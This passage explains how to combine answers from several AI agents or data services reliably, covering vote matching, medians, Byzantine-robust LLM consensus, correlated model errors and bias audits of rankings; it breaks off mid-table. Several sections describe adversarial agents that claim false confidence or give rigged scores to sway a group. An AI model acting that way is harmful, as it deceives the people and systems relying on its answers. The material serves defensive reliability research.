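Free-text answers need to be compared by meaning. "The supplier pays 1% for each week of delay" and "Late delivery costs the seller one percent weekly" should count as two votes for one answer. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Their program groups answers whose similarity is at least 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. This can recognise "$5M" and "$5,000,000" as the same answer, but it may also group "The chair costs $118" with "The chair costs $131", because the sentences differ only in one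 figure. It is safer to extract prices, dates and names first and require them to match exactly. For the remaining text, the overseer can ask a language model whether each of two answers follows from the other, and count them as the same only if both do. A person should check a sample of these judgements, since wrong matches can produce a false majority.

Majority voting is a poor way to combine lists from which items may be missing. Suppose three agents summarise the 40-page contract, and only one mentions the late-delivery clause on page 31. A vote would drop the clause. But if the agent cites the page, a program can look the clause up in seconds. The company should therefore collect every clause that any agent mentions and check each against the contract.

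### Medians and tolerances

When the answers are numbers, the median is much safer than the average. Suppose three healthy databases return $130, $131 and $133, and two faulty ones return $1 and $118. The average is $102.60, while the median is $130. If the faulty ones each returned $10,000 instead, the average would exceed $4,000 and the median would be $133.

If fewer than half the replies are faulty, the median stays within the range of the healthy ones. With five replies, at most two are faulty, and the median is the third-highest price. It could exceed every healthy price only if it and the two prices above it were all faulty, which would require three faults. The same argument applies at the lower end. Faulty databases can still push the median to the edge of the healthy range, so the guarantee is weaker when the healthy databases disagree more.

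The median can mislead if the overseer takes it separately for each part of an offer. If three databases return offers of $125 in four weeks, $131 in six weeks and $140 in two weeks, the medians are $131 and four weeks, but no database returned that offer.

The overseer also needs a tolerance, so that small differences between healthy databases don't trigger an alarm. A good basis for setting it is past comparisons from a period when people had confirmed the prices. If 99% of healthy replies were within $2 of the median, a tolerance of $3 would cause few false alarms. It would also be well below the $7 error that makes the agent choose the wrong chair in the earlier example. If healthy databases regularly differed by more than $7, comparing them could not prevent that mistake.

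The overseer should compare each reply with the median rather than with its nearest neighbour. With a $3 tolerance, every neighbouring pair in the prices $125, $128, $131, $134 and $137 matches, even though the lowest and highest are $12 apart. Only the middle three are within $3 of the median, $131. The overseer can accept the median if at least *f* + 1 replies, including the median itself, are within the tolerance.

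Outvoted replies are worth logging even when the vote succeeds, because a database that is outvoted every time for a week has probably stopped updating. A single disagreement may only mean that an update was a few minutes late.

### When there is no majority

Suppose three databases return prices of $118, $125 and $131 for a chair. This could not happen if at most one were faulty and the healthy ones agreed. Either more databases are faulty than the company planned for, or healthy ones are returning prices for different things. One might be giving the price of the chair with armrests. The overseer should check what each reply describes and ask again with a more exact product code.

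If the replies still differ, the company can ask more databases. Asking the same ones again helps little, because a frozen feed will return $118 every time. The overseer should also decide in advance what rule to use for accepting an answer. Adding databases until one price is ahead gives wrong prices more chances to be accepted.

The most common answer isn't reliable enough if it has fewer than *f* + 1 votes. If five databases split two, one, one and one, the two that agree may be the two faulty ones. The company then needs a better source, such as a call to the supplier, or a safe default. The generals retreat by default, and the purchasing agent could hold the order. Sometimes part of the work can still go ahead. If the only rival chair cost $140, all three prices would lead to the same choice of chair, and the agent would need the exact price only to place the order.

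### A claim to withstand six malicious agents out of seven

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to groups of language models that answer the same question. Under the 3*f* + 1 rule, a group of seven can withstand two Byzantine members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that withstands six.

In their method, each agent's answer gets a confidence score between 0 and 1. An agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher than its own. The group then adopts the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties, so one confident agent can outvote six others. In one version, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong estimates it from the model's internal activity.

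The team tried six network layouts, which determine which agents can talk to each other. It tested the star layout twice, once with a malicious agent at the centre and once with the honest agent there. With stated confidence, the group of agents got 90–100% of the arithmetic problems right but only 20–40% of the safety questions. With the classifier, the group scored 100% on both in every layout.

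The "malicious" agents were weaker models answering as well as they could, not trying to deceive anyone. The tests put GPT-3.5-turbo agents alongside one GPT-4o-mini, or Llama 3 agents alongside one Llama 3.1. In the arithmetic tests where agents stated their confidence, 59–70% of their first answers were right. Even if GPT-4o-mini was always right, the six other agents must have been right more than half the time, so on many of the problems, far fewer than six agents can have been wrong.

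The classifier's job was harder because only one agent in seven was right at the start. But each task had just ten questions, which the team had picked because strong models tended to answer them correctly and weak ones didn't. A method that gets all ten right could still have a true success rate as low as 74%. A company that buys answers from outside services also can't read the models' internal activity.

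Even a large and well-controlled version of this experiment would not refute the theorem, because a general has nothing to check an order against, whereas an agent told that the answer to a sum is 35 can redo the sum. When members can judge an answer on its merits, one right answer may be enough, just as one provider is enough when the company can verify a matrix product with Freivalds' check. The price of a chair is more like the general's order, since an agent can't work out by reasoning whether $118 or $131 is current. Using cleverer agents therefore doesn't reduce the number of databases the company needs.

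### Letting the receiver judge

A dishonest agent can also lie about its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues demonstrated this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (May 2026). They put one adversary in a group with four GPT-4o-mini agents and two GPT-3.5-turbo agents. The adversary gave poor answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the group's majority answer under the confidence-weighted method was right only 35–43% of the time.

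Their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each answer it receives.
3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, where *F* is the assumed limit on bad neighbours, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest, and the group repeats the exchange.

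With the same adversary, groups using this method got 79–80% right. Seven agents and six rounds take 91 model calls.

The team also tested four agents running GPT-5.6-sol against three adversaries on a harder mathematics contest. The confidence-weighted method scored 10.0% and Self-Anchored Consensus 93.3%. But all four agents had answered every problem correctly before the exchange began, so a plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%, with at least four of the seven votes correct on every problem. On the 100 easier problems, the group did about as well as a GPT-4o-mini agent working alone, which scored 77–81%. Small open-weight models did gain from working in groups, which scored 72–74% on a set of 500 problems, compared with about 68% for the stronger model alone.

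These results are good evidence that receivers should do their own scoring, but much weaker evidence that discussion improves on a vote. An overseer comparing services should at least record every answer before any service sees the others', so that a vote on the original answers is still possible.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, in a sufficiently connected network, the answers that an agent keeps have scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns these scores itself, and the team acknowledges that an overconfident agent can throw out correct answers and stay wrong. The team also tested only one kind of adversary.

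### Choosing an answer without a leader

In some earlier systems, a leader agent proposed an answer for the others to vote on. A series of bad leaders can delay the decision, and a mediocre proposal can win because most of the voters would have done worse. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, which has no leader. Worker agents all answer at once, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or fails to address the question. The system combines the evaluators' scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the sets of scores, and returns the answer with the highest combined score.

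DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Leader-based voting got 64 right when the leader needed two-thirds of the votes and 50 when the leader needed a majority. Jo and Park calculated those two scores with a simplified model, which assumed that the leader would always propose the answer about a third or halfway down the ranking. They did not test a plain vote on the workers' answers. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were malicious, while the simulated leader-based systems took longer with each bad leader.

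Jo and Park then took one question with eight honest evaluators and added malicious ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators but failed with seven, which is still a minority of the 15. The geometric median limits the damage that such a minority can do, but with several criteria it can fall outside the range of the honest scores. The ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores would stay within the honest range, and for the totals in the paper it would still have put a correct answer ahead of the bad one, by 66 to 39.

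Good aggregation doesn't make up for poor evaluators. In the same example, with only one malicious evaluator, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0 and a right one 55.6.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues say their agent meets the "six sigma" manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The agent splits a task into small steps and has cheap models from different developers carry out each step five times. It groups the answers by meaning and accepts the largest group if it holds at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise it requests four more answers at a time, up to 13 in all. A language model then picks the answer it judges most correct and complete from the winning group.

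The reliability figures come from a formula. If each model errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> = 0.00116,

or about 1,160 errors per million steps. For 13 models, the paper gives 3.4 per million, although the same formula actually yields about 1.0. Confirming a rate of 3.4 by counting would take nearly 900,000 steps without a single error.

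The formula for 13 votes also doesn't describe what the agent does, because the agent stops at five votes unless they are split. According to the paper's text, a three-to-two split leads to more votes, but in its pseudocode the agent accepts three out of five, which leaves the error rate at 1,160 per million if the wrong answers match. Even if the agent follows the text, it accepts a mistake shared by four or five of the first five models. Under the paper's assumptions, that happens about 30 times per million steps, nine times the claimed rate. Another formula in the paper, which allows for some shared errors between models, gives an error rate of about 4,000 per million.

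Five votes may still be much better than one, and a split vote is a useful warning. In one of the paper's examples, the models disagreed on whether a security problem was "critical" or "high", which prompted a person to review it.

Patel and colleagues justify using 2*f* + 1 models instead of 3*f* + 1 by calling wrong answers "crash faults", because the models aren't malicious. But a crash fault normally means that a computer stops responding. Lamport and colleagues describe this milder assumption as one where a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". Canini's lecture notes on fault tolerance list incorrect computation as a Byzantine fault and software bugs among its causes, so a wrong answer is a Byzantine fault even if it's an honest mistake.

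The number 2*f* + 1 is still right for this design, because a single trusted program counts the votes. The name matters when someone uses it to decide how many services to ask. If databases could only crash, every price they returned would be correct, and the purchasing agent could safely order at $118 based on the first reply.

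## When several services make the same mistake

A company that takes a vote among three price databases assumes that two of them will rarely be wrong about the same chair at the same time. That assumption fails if the databases share a feed. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several components fail on the same input, often for the same reason.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

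Software engineers were arguing about this problem long before language models existed. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The method relies on the assumption that separate teams rarely make the same mistake.

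*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

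The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared ones came from students at both universities.

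Avižienis and three former students objected that the programming in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been casual, the testing light and the problem small. Their own later study had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before its programs were accepted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Their argument was stronger, since the critics had not measured how often their programs failed together. A NASA experiment in which one of the critics took part also found evidence against independence, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own.

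Voting still helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one.

An objection that matters more for agents came from one critic, who argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed, because a system that has to act has also failed if it produces no answer. The purchasing agent can usually hold the order when there is no majority, much as Swedish railway signals turned red when two separately written control programs disagreed. The greater danger is that several services return the same wrong price.

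### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)<sup>2</sup>. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

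P(both fail) = μ<sup>2</sup> + σ<sup>2</sup>,

where μ is the average failure rate and σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Independence would give μ<sup>2</sup> alone, so it holds only if every input is equally hard. A low failure rate does not make failures independent.

Suppose each of three services fails 5% of the time. If all inputs are equally hard, the chance that at least two fail is

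3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>3</sup> = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

Now suppose all the failures fall on a hard tenth of inputs, where each service fails half the time. The average failure rate is still 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. On a hard input, the chance that at least two services fail is

3 × 0.5<sup>2</sup> × 0.5 + 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.5.

Since one input in ten is hard, the vote fails 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the time, as often as a single service. In the formula for two services, μ<sup>2</sup> is 0.0025 and σ<sup>2</sup> is 0.1 × 0.5<sup>2</sup> − 0.0025 = 0.0225, so both fail 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 2.5% of the time, ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

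The result depends on how concentrated the failures are. In every row of this table, each service fails 5% of the time overall:

| Where the failures fall | Failure rate there | Two services both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all inputs equally | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| On a fifth of inputs | 25% | 1.25% | 3.1% |
| On a tenth | 50% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| On a twelfth | 60% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
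| On a twentieth | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

When services fail on a hard input more than half the time, adding voters makes the vote more likely to fail. In the fourth row, a very large group would get almost every hard input wrong, and the vote would fail 8.3% of the time. The table counts any majority of failures as a failed vote, so its failure rates are too high for services whose wrong answers differ, since the overseer would at least see that they disagree.

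In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions that teams deliberately build in different ways. Different inputs may be hard for two such methods, A and B. The chance that both fail is then μ<sub>A</sub>μ<sub>B</sub> plus the covariance of their difficulties, which is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the price database fails only on the tenth of chairs whose prices changed recently, and gets half of those wrong. A program that reads suppliers' websites fails only on a different tenth, the chairs with complicated lists of options, and also gets half of those wrong. Each source is wrong 5% of the time, but they are never wrong together, whereas independent sources with the same error rates would both be wrong 0.25% of the time.

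### Shared mistakes among language models

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap. People are now trying the approach again. Asking several models the same question is even cheaper, but the models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Some of this excess is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. In a second dataset of 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about seven percentage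 points, as did sharing a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement says little. Their measure is

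κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Across 130 models, κ between developers rose with capability. The team also found that models judging other models' answers favour those similar to themselves. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. An overseer who uses one model to check another may therefore miss the errors they share.

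Kohli (2026) expressed the loss as a number of votes. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. No number of similar models could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. A third of the sentences were ones on which people themselves disagreed most, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

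A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Choosing among several models' answers cannot help on a problem that all of them get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and every model missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The expected share, based on correlations between pairs of models, was 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

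### Where shared mistakes come from

The first source of shared mistakes is training data. Most large models learn from much of the same public text, so an error that many websites repeat can end up in all of these models. Developers also train models on the output of other models, which can pass on the older models' mistakes.

Different brands may also sell the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the 3,100 questions that both got wrong, differing on about four. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A match that close is hard to explain unless the models share an origin or the benchmark's records contain a mistake. The three shadow APIs with almost identical scores on medical questions may be a similar case.

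Some search engines share an index. DuckDuckGo and Ecosia have long relied on Microsoft's Bing for many of their results, and both stopped working properly when Bing failed in May 2024. That outage was easy to notice, but a page missing from Bing's index could also be missing from the other two without producing an error. Similarly, if ten companies host an open-weight model with the same outdated software, they may all format tool calls wrongly.

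A company can cause a common-mode failure itself. If its agent requests a chair's price without specifying whether the chair has armrests, every database may return the price of the wrong chair. Querying more databases won't help, because they all receive the same ambiguous request.

### Estimating error rates from disagreements

An overseer who has only the services' answers can still learn something about their reliability. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates from their differing records of the same patients. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its two repeated steps for language models. Starting from provisional answers, such as the majority's, the method:

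1. estimates each source's error rates by comparing it with the provisional answers;
2. recalculates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the more reliable sources.

It repeats these steps until the figures settle.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose databases A, B and C answer thousands of yes-or-no questions such as "Does this chair cost more than $125?" A and B disagree on 14% of them, A and C on 23%, and B and C on 26%. A disagrees least with the others, so it is probably the best. If the errors are independent and equally likely for both answers, the error rates *a* and *b* and the rate of disagreement *d*<sub>AB</sub> satisfy

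1 − 2*d*<sub>AB</sub> = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*),

and the same holds for the other pairs. Combining the three equations gives

(1 − 2*a*)<sup>2</sup> = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81,

so *a* is 5%, assuming A is right more often than not. The same calculation gives 10% for B and 20% for C, although the overseer does not know the answer to a single question.

Now suppose B and C copy the same stale feed and are wrong on the same 20% of questions, while A is still wrong on 5%. B and C never disagree, and each disagrees with A on 23% of questions. The equations then give an error rate of 0% for B and C and 23% for A, so the most accurate database appears to be the least accurate.

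The method's performance therefore depends on how correlated the errors are. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated independent errors and found that the method recovered 88.7% of the true labels from three votes per item, compared with 85.4% for a majority vote. On Kohli's panel of judges, whose errors were correlated, neither this method nor weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between that panel and one with independent errors.

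Known answers can correct the error rates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, held the answers fixed for examples with trusted labels and used them to set each labeller's initial error rates. In the chair example, known-answer probes would show that B and C are wrong 20% of the time, but the method would still treat them as independent sources. If A returns yes and the others return no, A's error rate of 5% gives odds of 19 to 1 for yes. B and C each give odds of 4 to 1 for no, which multiply to 16 to 1, so yes narrowly wins. If A were wrong 10% of the time, its odds would be only 9 to 1, and the method would choose the stale databases' answer. The overseer has to count B and C as one source, with odds of 4 to 1.

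Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the correct answers are unknown. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could establish that at least 11% were. It cannot catch two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

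### Choosing sources that fail differently

The overseer should start by asking each provider where its data come from, which model or search index it uses and who hosts it. Some will not say, but two databases that misspell the same product name, or change their prices in the same minute, probably have a common supplier. Sources with the same supplier should share one vote.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested a similar rule with 17 models that answer questions about images. Each family of related models voted first, and then the families voted. On questions where the best model was correct but related models had outvoted it, this raised accuracy from zero to between 18% and 26%. These were at most 6.5% of all questions, so the rule can have added no more than about 1.7 percentage points to overall accuracy.

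The overseer should next send all the candidate services the same known-answer probes and count how often they fail together. If two services each fail 5% of 400 probes, about one joint failure is expected if they fail independently, and about ten if all their failures fall on the same hard tenth of inputs. An alarm set at four or more joint failures would go off about 2% of the time in the first case and about 99% of the time in the second. The overseer should also record whether the wrong answers match.

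Knowing how often each pair of services fails together is not enough to predict how often a vote will fail. Suppose three services each fail 10 of 100 probes, and every pair fails together on two. A majority vote fails twice if all three services fail the same two probes, but six times if each pair fails on a different two. Running the intended voting rule on the probes and counting its failures is safer.

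When choosing an additional source, a different method is usually a better bet than a different brand. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one measure, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another measure it rose slightly. Their formula shows why the gain is small. If two sources accept false claims at rates *p* and *q* and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

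*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If two sources each err 10% of the time (*p* = *q* = 10%), lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing one source with another that errs half as often, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces them to 2.9%.

If only language models can do the job, comparing their writing can help the overseer choose models that are less likely to make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' replies together. Replies with similar patterns compress better together than apart. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability. The gain is modest, but the overseer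 can get it without knowing any correct answers.

A source that works differently is more useful for catching a shared mistake. For the contract, a program that searches for words such as "late" and "penalty" would miss clauses with unusual wording, but it would still search past page 25, where a language model stopped. For the chair, a written quote from the supplier does not depend on any database's feed. Such a source may be too slow or too crude to count equally in a vote. The company can instead take everyday prices from the best database, get a quote before any large order, and hold the order if the two differ.

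## Testing for bias and unequal treatment

An agent can catch a wrong price by checking it against a written quote, but it can't detect a biased ranking this way, because every entry may be correct even when the order is biased.

American Airlines profited for years from biased ordering of flight search results. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, the reservation system that American ran and that travel agents used to book flights on most airlines. Staff at American noticed that travel agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when it wasn't the best one. The staff then began choosing sorting rules that favored American's flights, and the first result was often an American flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. A travel agent who checked that flight's times and fare would have found no mistake.

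Bias can mean that a component favours some party or answer, or that it serves some users or requests worse than others. The two can occur separately. A search engine can favour its owner's suppliers while giving every customer the same list, and a model API can be impartial between suppliers but give one customer shorter, weaker answers. The overseer tests for favouritism by changing what the component is judging, and for unequal service by changing who is asking, or why.

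### Changing one attribute at a time

Social scientists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of equivalent job applications that differ only in a detail such as the name, with "Emily" on one and "Lakisha" on the other. A consistent difference in the replies must come from that detail.

The purchasing company can do the same with its model API. Suppose it suspects that the gateway adds an instruction to favour a supplier called Acme. It takes 400 past comparisons of two offers and sends each one twice. One of the offers carries Acme's name the first time and an unfamiliar name, Birch, the second. The price, delivery date, rival offer and order of the offers stay the same within each pair. The company then counts how often the model recommends the renamed offer:

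| | Recommended as Birch | Not recommended as Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended as Acme** | 188 | 30 |
| **Not recommended as Acme** | 12 | 170 |

In 358 pairs the name made no difference. The other 42 contain all the evidence about favouritism, and McNemar's test, named after the American psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only those. Some of them would occur anyway, because the model's replies vary by chance, but chance should favour each name equally often. The 42 pairs are therefore like 42 coin flips, with 21 expected for Acme. The statistic is

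(30 − 12)<sup>2</sup> / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7.

If the name had no effect, a value this large would occur only about 0.55% of the time.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The model recommended the offer in 54.5% of cases under the name Acme and 50.0% under the name Birch. If those figures came from two separate sets of 400 comparisons, the p-value would be about 20%, because differences between the comparisons would hide the effect of the name.

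The result doesn't show why the model prefers Acme. Its training data may have included good reviews of Acme, or the gateway may have instructed it to favour Acme. To separate the two explanations, the company can run the same pairs through the developer's own API. Models have lasting preferences among identical tools, and *AgentProv*'s test relies on these preferences. *BiasBusters* (2025) measured them and found that some models favoured particular tools, while others favoured whichever tool was at a particular place in the list.

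### Auditing a ranking

The overseer can't rename a supplier inside a live search engine. But if the engine declares how it sorts its results, the overseer can check whether it keeps to that rule. Suppose the company asks for chairs in order of price, cheapest first, and receives this list:

| Position | Supplier | Price | Does the engine's owner have a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $131 | Yes |
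| 2 | B | $118 | No |
| 3 | C | $121 | No |
| 4 | D | $125 | No |
| 5 | E | $140 | Yes |
| 6 | F | $128 | No |

Six suppliers make 15 pairs, and five of those pairs are in the wrong order. In all five, a supplier that the owner has a stake in is ranked above a cheaper independent one. The four independent suppliers are in the correct order among themselves. A faulty sorting program would also rank some independent suppliers above cheaper ones that the owner has a stake in.

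The result from one list could still be due to chance, and the five errors aren't independent, since four involve supplier A. The overseer should therefore count whole searches rather than individual errors. If the owner's suppliers rank too high in 64 of 100 searches for unrelated products and too low in the other 36, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

A declared rule can itself be biased. Staff at SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, chose ranking criteria, such as nonstop service, that matched what set the airline's flights apart. In 1984 US regulators required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. This allowed outsiders to judge the rule as well as the system's compliance with it.

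The only stated rule for ranking results in the company's search engine is "relevance", which nobody outside can calculate. The overseer can instead compare the engine's results with those of other services, ideally ones that don't share its index. If the owner's suppliers average second place on this engine and sixth on the others, while similar independent suppliers rank about the same on all of them, the engine probably favours its owner.

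A difference between two services' answers is weak evidence of bias, because even one service's answers to the same question vary widely. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. They measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. The websites that ChatGPT and Gemini cited for the same question had an average overlap of 5.4%. When the same service was asked the question again, the overlap was still only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. ChatGPT's product recommendations differed between repeats about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews. An overseer therefore has to repeat each search and measure this ordinary variation before drawing conclusions from a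 difference between services.

The audit also has to access the service the same way the agent does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the chatbot's website, then sent the same question to the provider's API less than a third of a second after capturing the first answer. The websites cited in the two answers overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. The chatbot's website and the API may have used different models, but a company whose agent uses the API would learn little from testing the website.

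### Google Shopping and the missing neutral ranking

Google Shopping is the best-known documented case of a search service favouring its own product. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its comparison shopping service over rivals in 13 European countries. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), Google displayed its own service's results prominently, in boxes with pictures and text. Rivals' results appeared as plain blue links, which Google's adjustment algorithms could push down the page. Google's own results were not subject to this demotion.

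A lower court upheld the fine in 2021, although it found no proof that the practice had harmed competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. An agent that receives search results as plain text would not see the boxes and pictures, but a demotion would still change the list it receives.

Bias can be measured without agreeing on a neutral ranking. Reasonable people disagree about whether a cheap supplier should come before a fast one, for example. In the Google case, the Commission compared the treatment of Google's own service with the treatment of its rivals. Whatever the best order was, demotion applied only to the rivals. A paired test requires only agreement that the changed attribute shouldn't matter.

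The objection is stronger when the attribute could matter. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT included Verizon in its top five telecommunications recommendations in 88.0% of responses, regardless of who asked or how they worded the question. Gemini included T-Mobile in 93.2%. Both are among the largest American carriers, so a top five without them would be more surprising, though the paper treats this rigidity as a failure of neutrality. In such cases the company has to choose its own standard, such as the total cost of 200 chairs delivered by June, and measure how far the ranking departs from it.

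Measured bias also doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The Court of Justice said that a dominant company doesn't, as a general rule, break competition law merely by treating its own products better, and it based its judgment on the specific circumstances of Google's case. The purchasing company needs much less evidence to change search engines than a regulator needs to impose a fine.

### Skewed results that reach agents

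Agents already receive paid results, though few cases are known. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside services. Of 101,363 open endpoints, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads in response to the researchers' queries. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit label such as "sponsored", and 64.9% of the links hid their destination.

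Most of the ads whose type the team could identify were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission and may leave the order of results unchanged. The team found only 197 sponsored placements, on nine servers, that could change which products an agent receives or how they rank. The true numbers are probably higher, because the team couldn't test another 159,724 endpoints that required credentials.

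Pouryousef and colleagues sent 171 tools the same queries in five rounds, 15 minutes apart, to find out whether the tools choose ads to suit the request. Identical queries returned almost the same ads, with an average overlap of 0.938. The overlap fell by 0.42 when the topic changed, and by 0.40 when the topic stayed the same but the purpose changed, for example when the query added that the user wanted to buy. A query about a chair that shows no intent to buy would therefore be a poor test of what an agent sees when it is ready to order one.

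Ranking affects agents much as it affects travel agents. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and badges, then recorded which one an AI model bought. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that sold 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner sold about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Badges had these effects on a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

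| Badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
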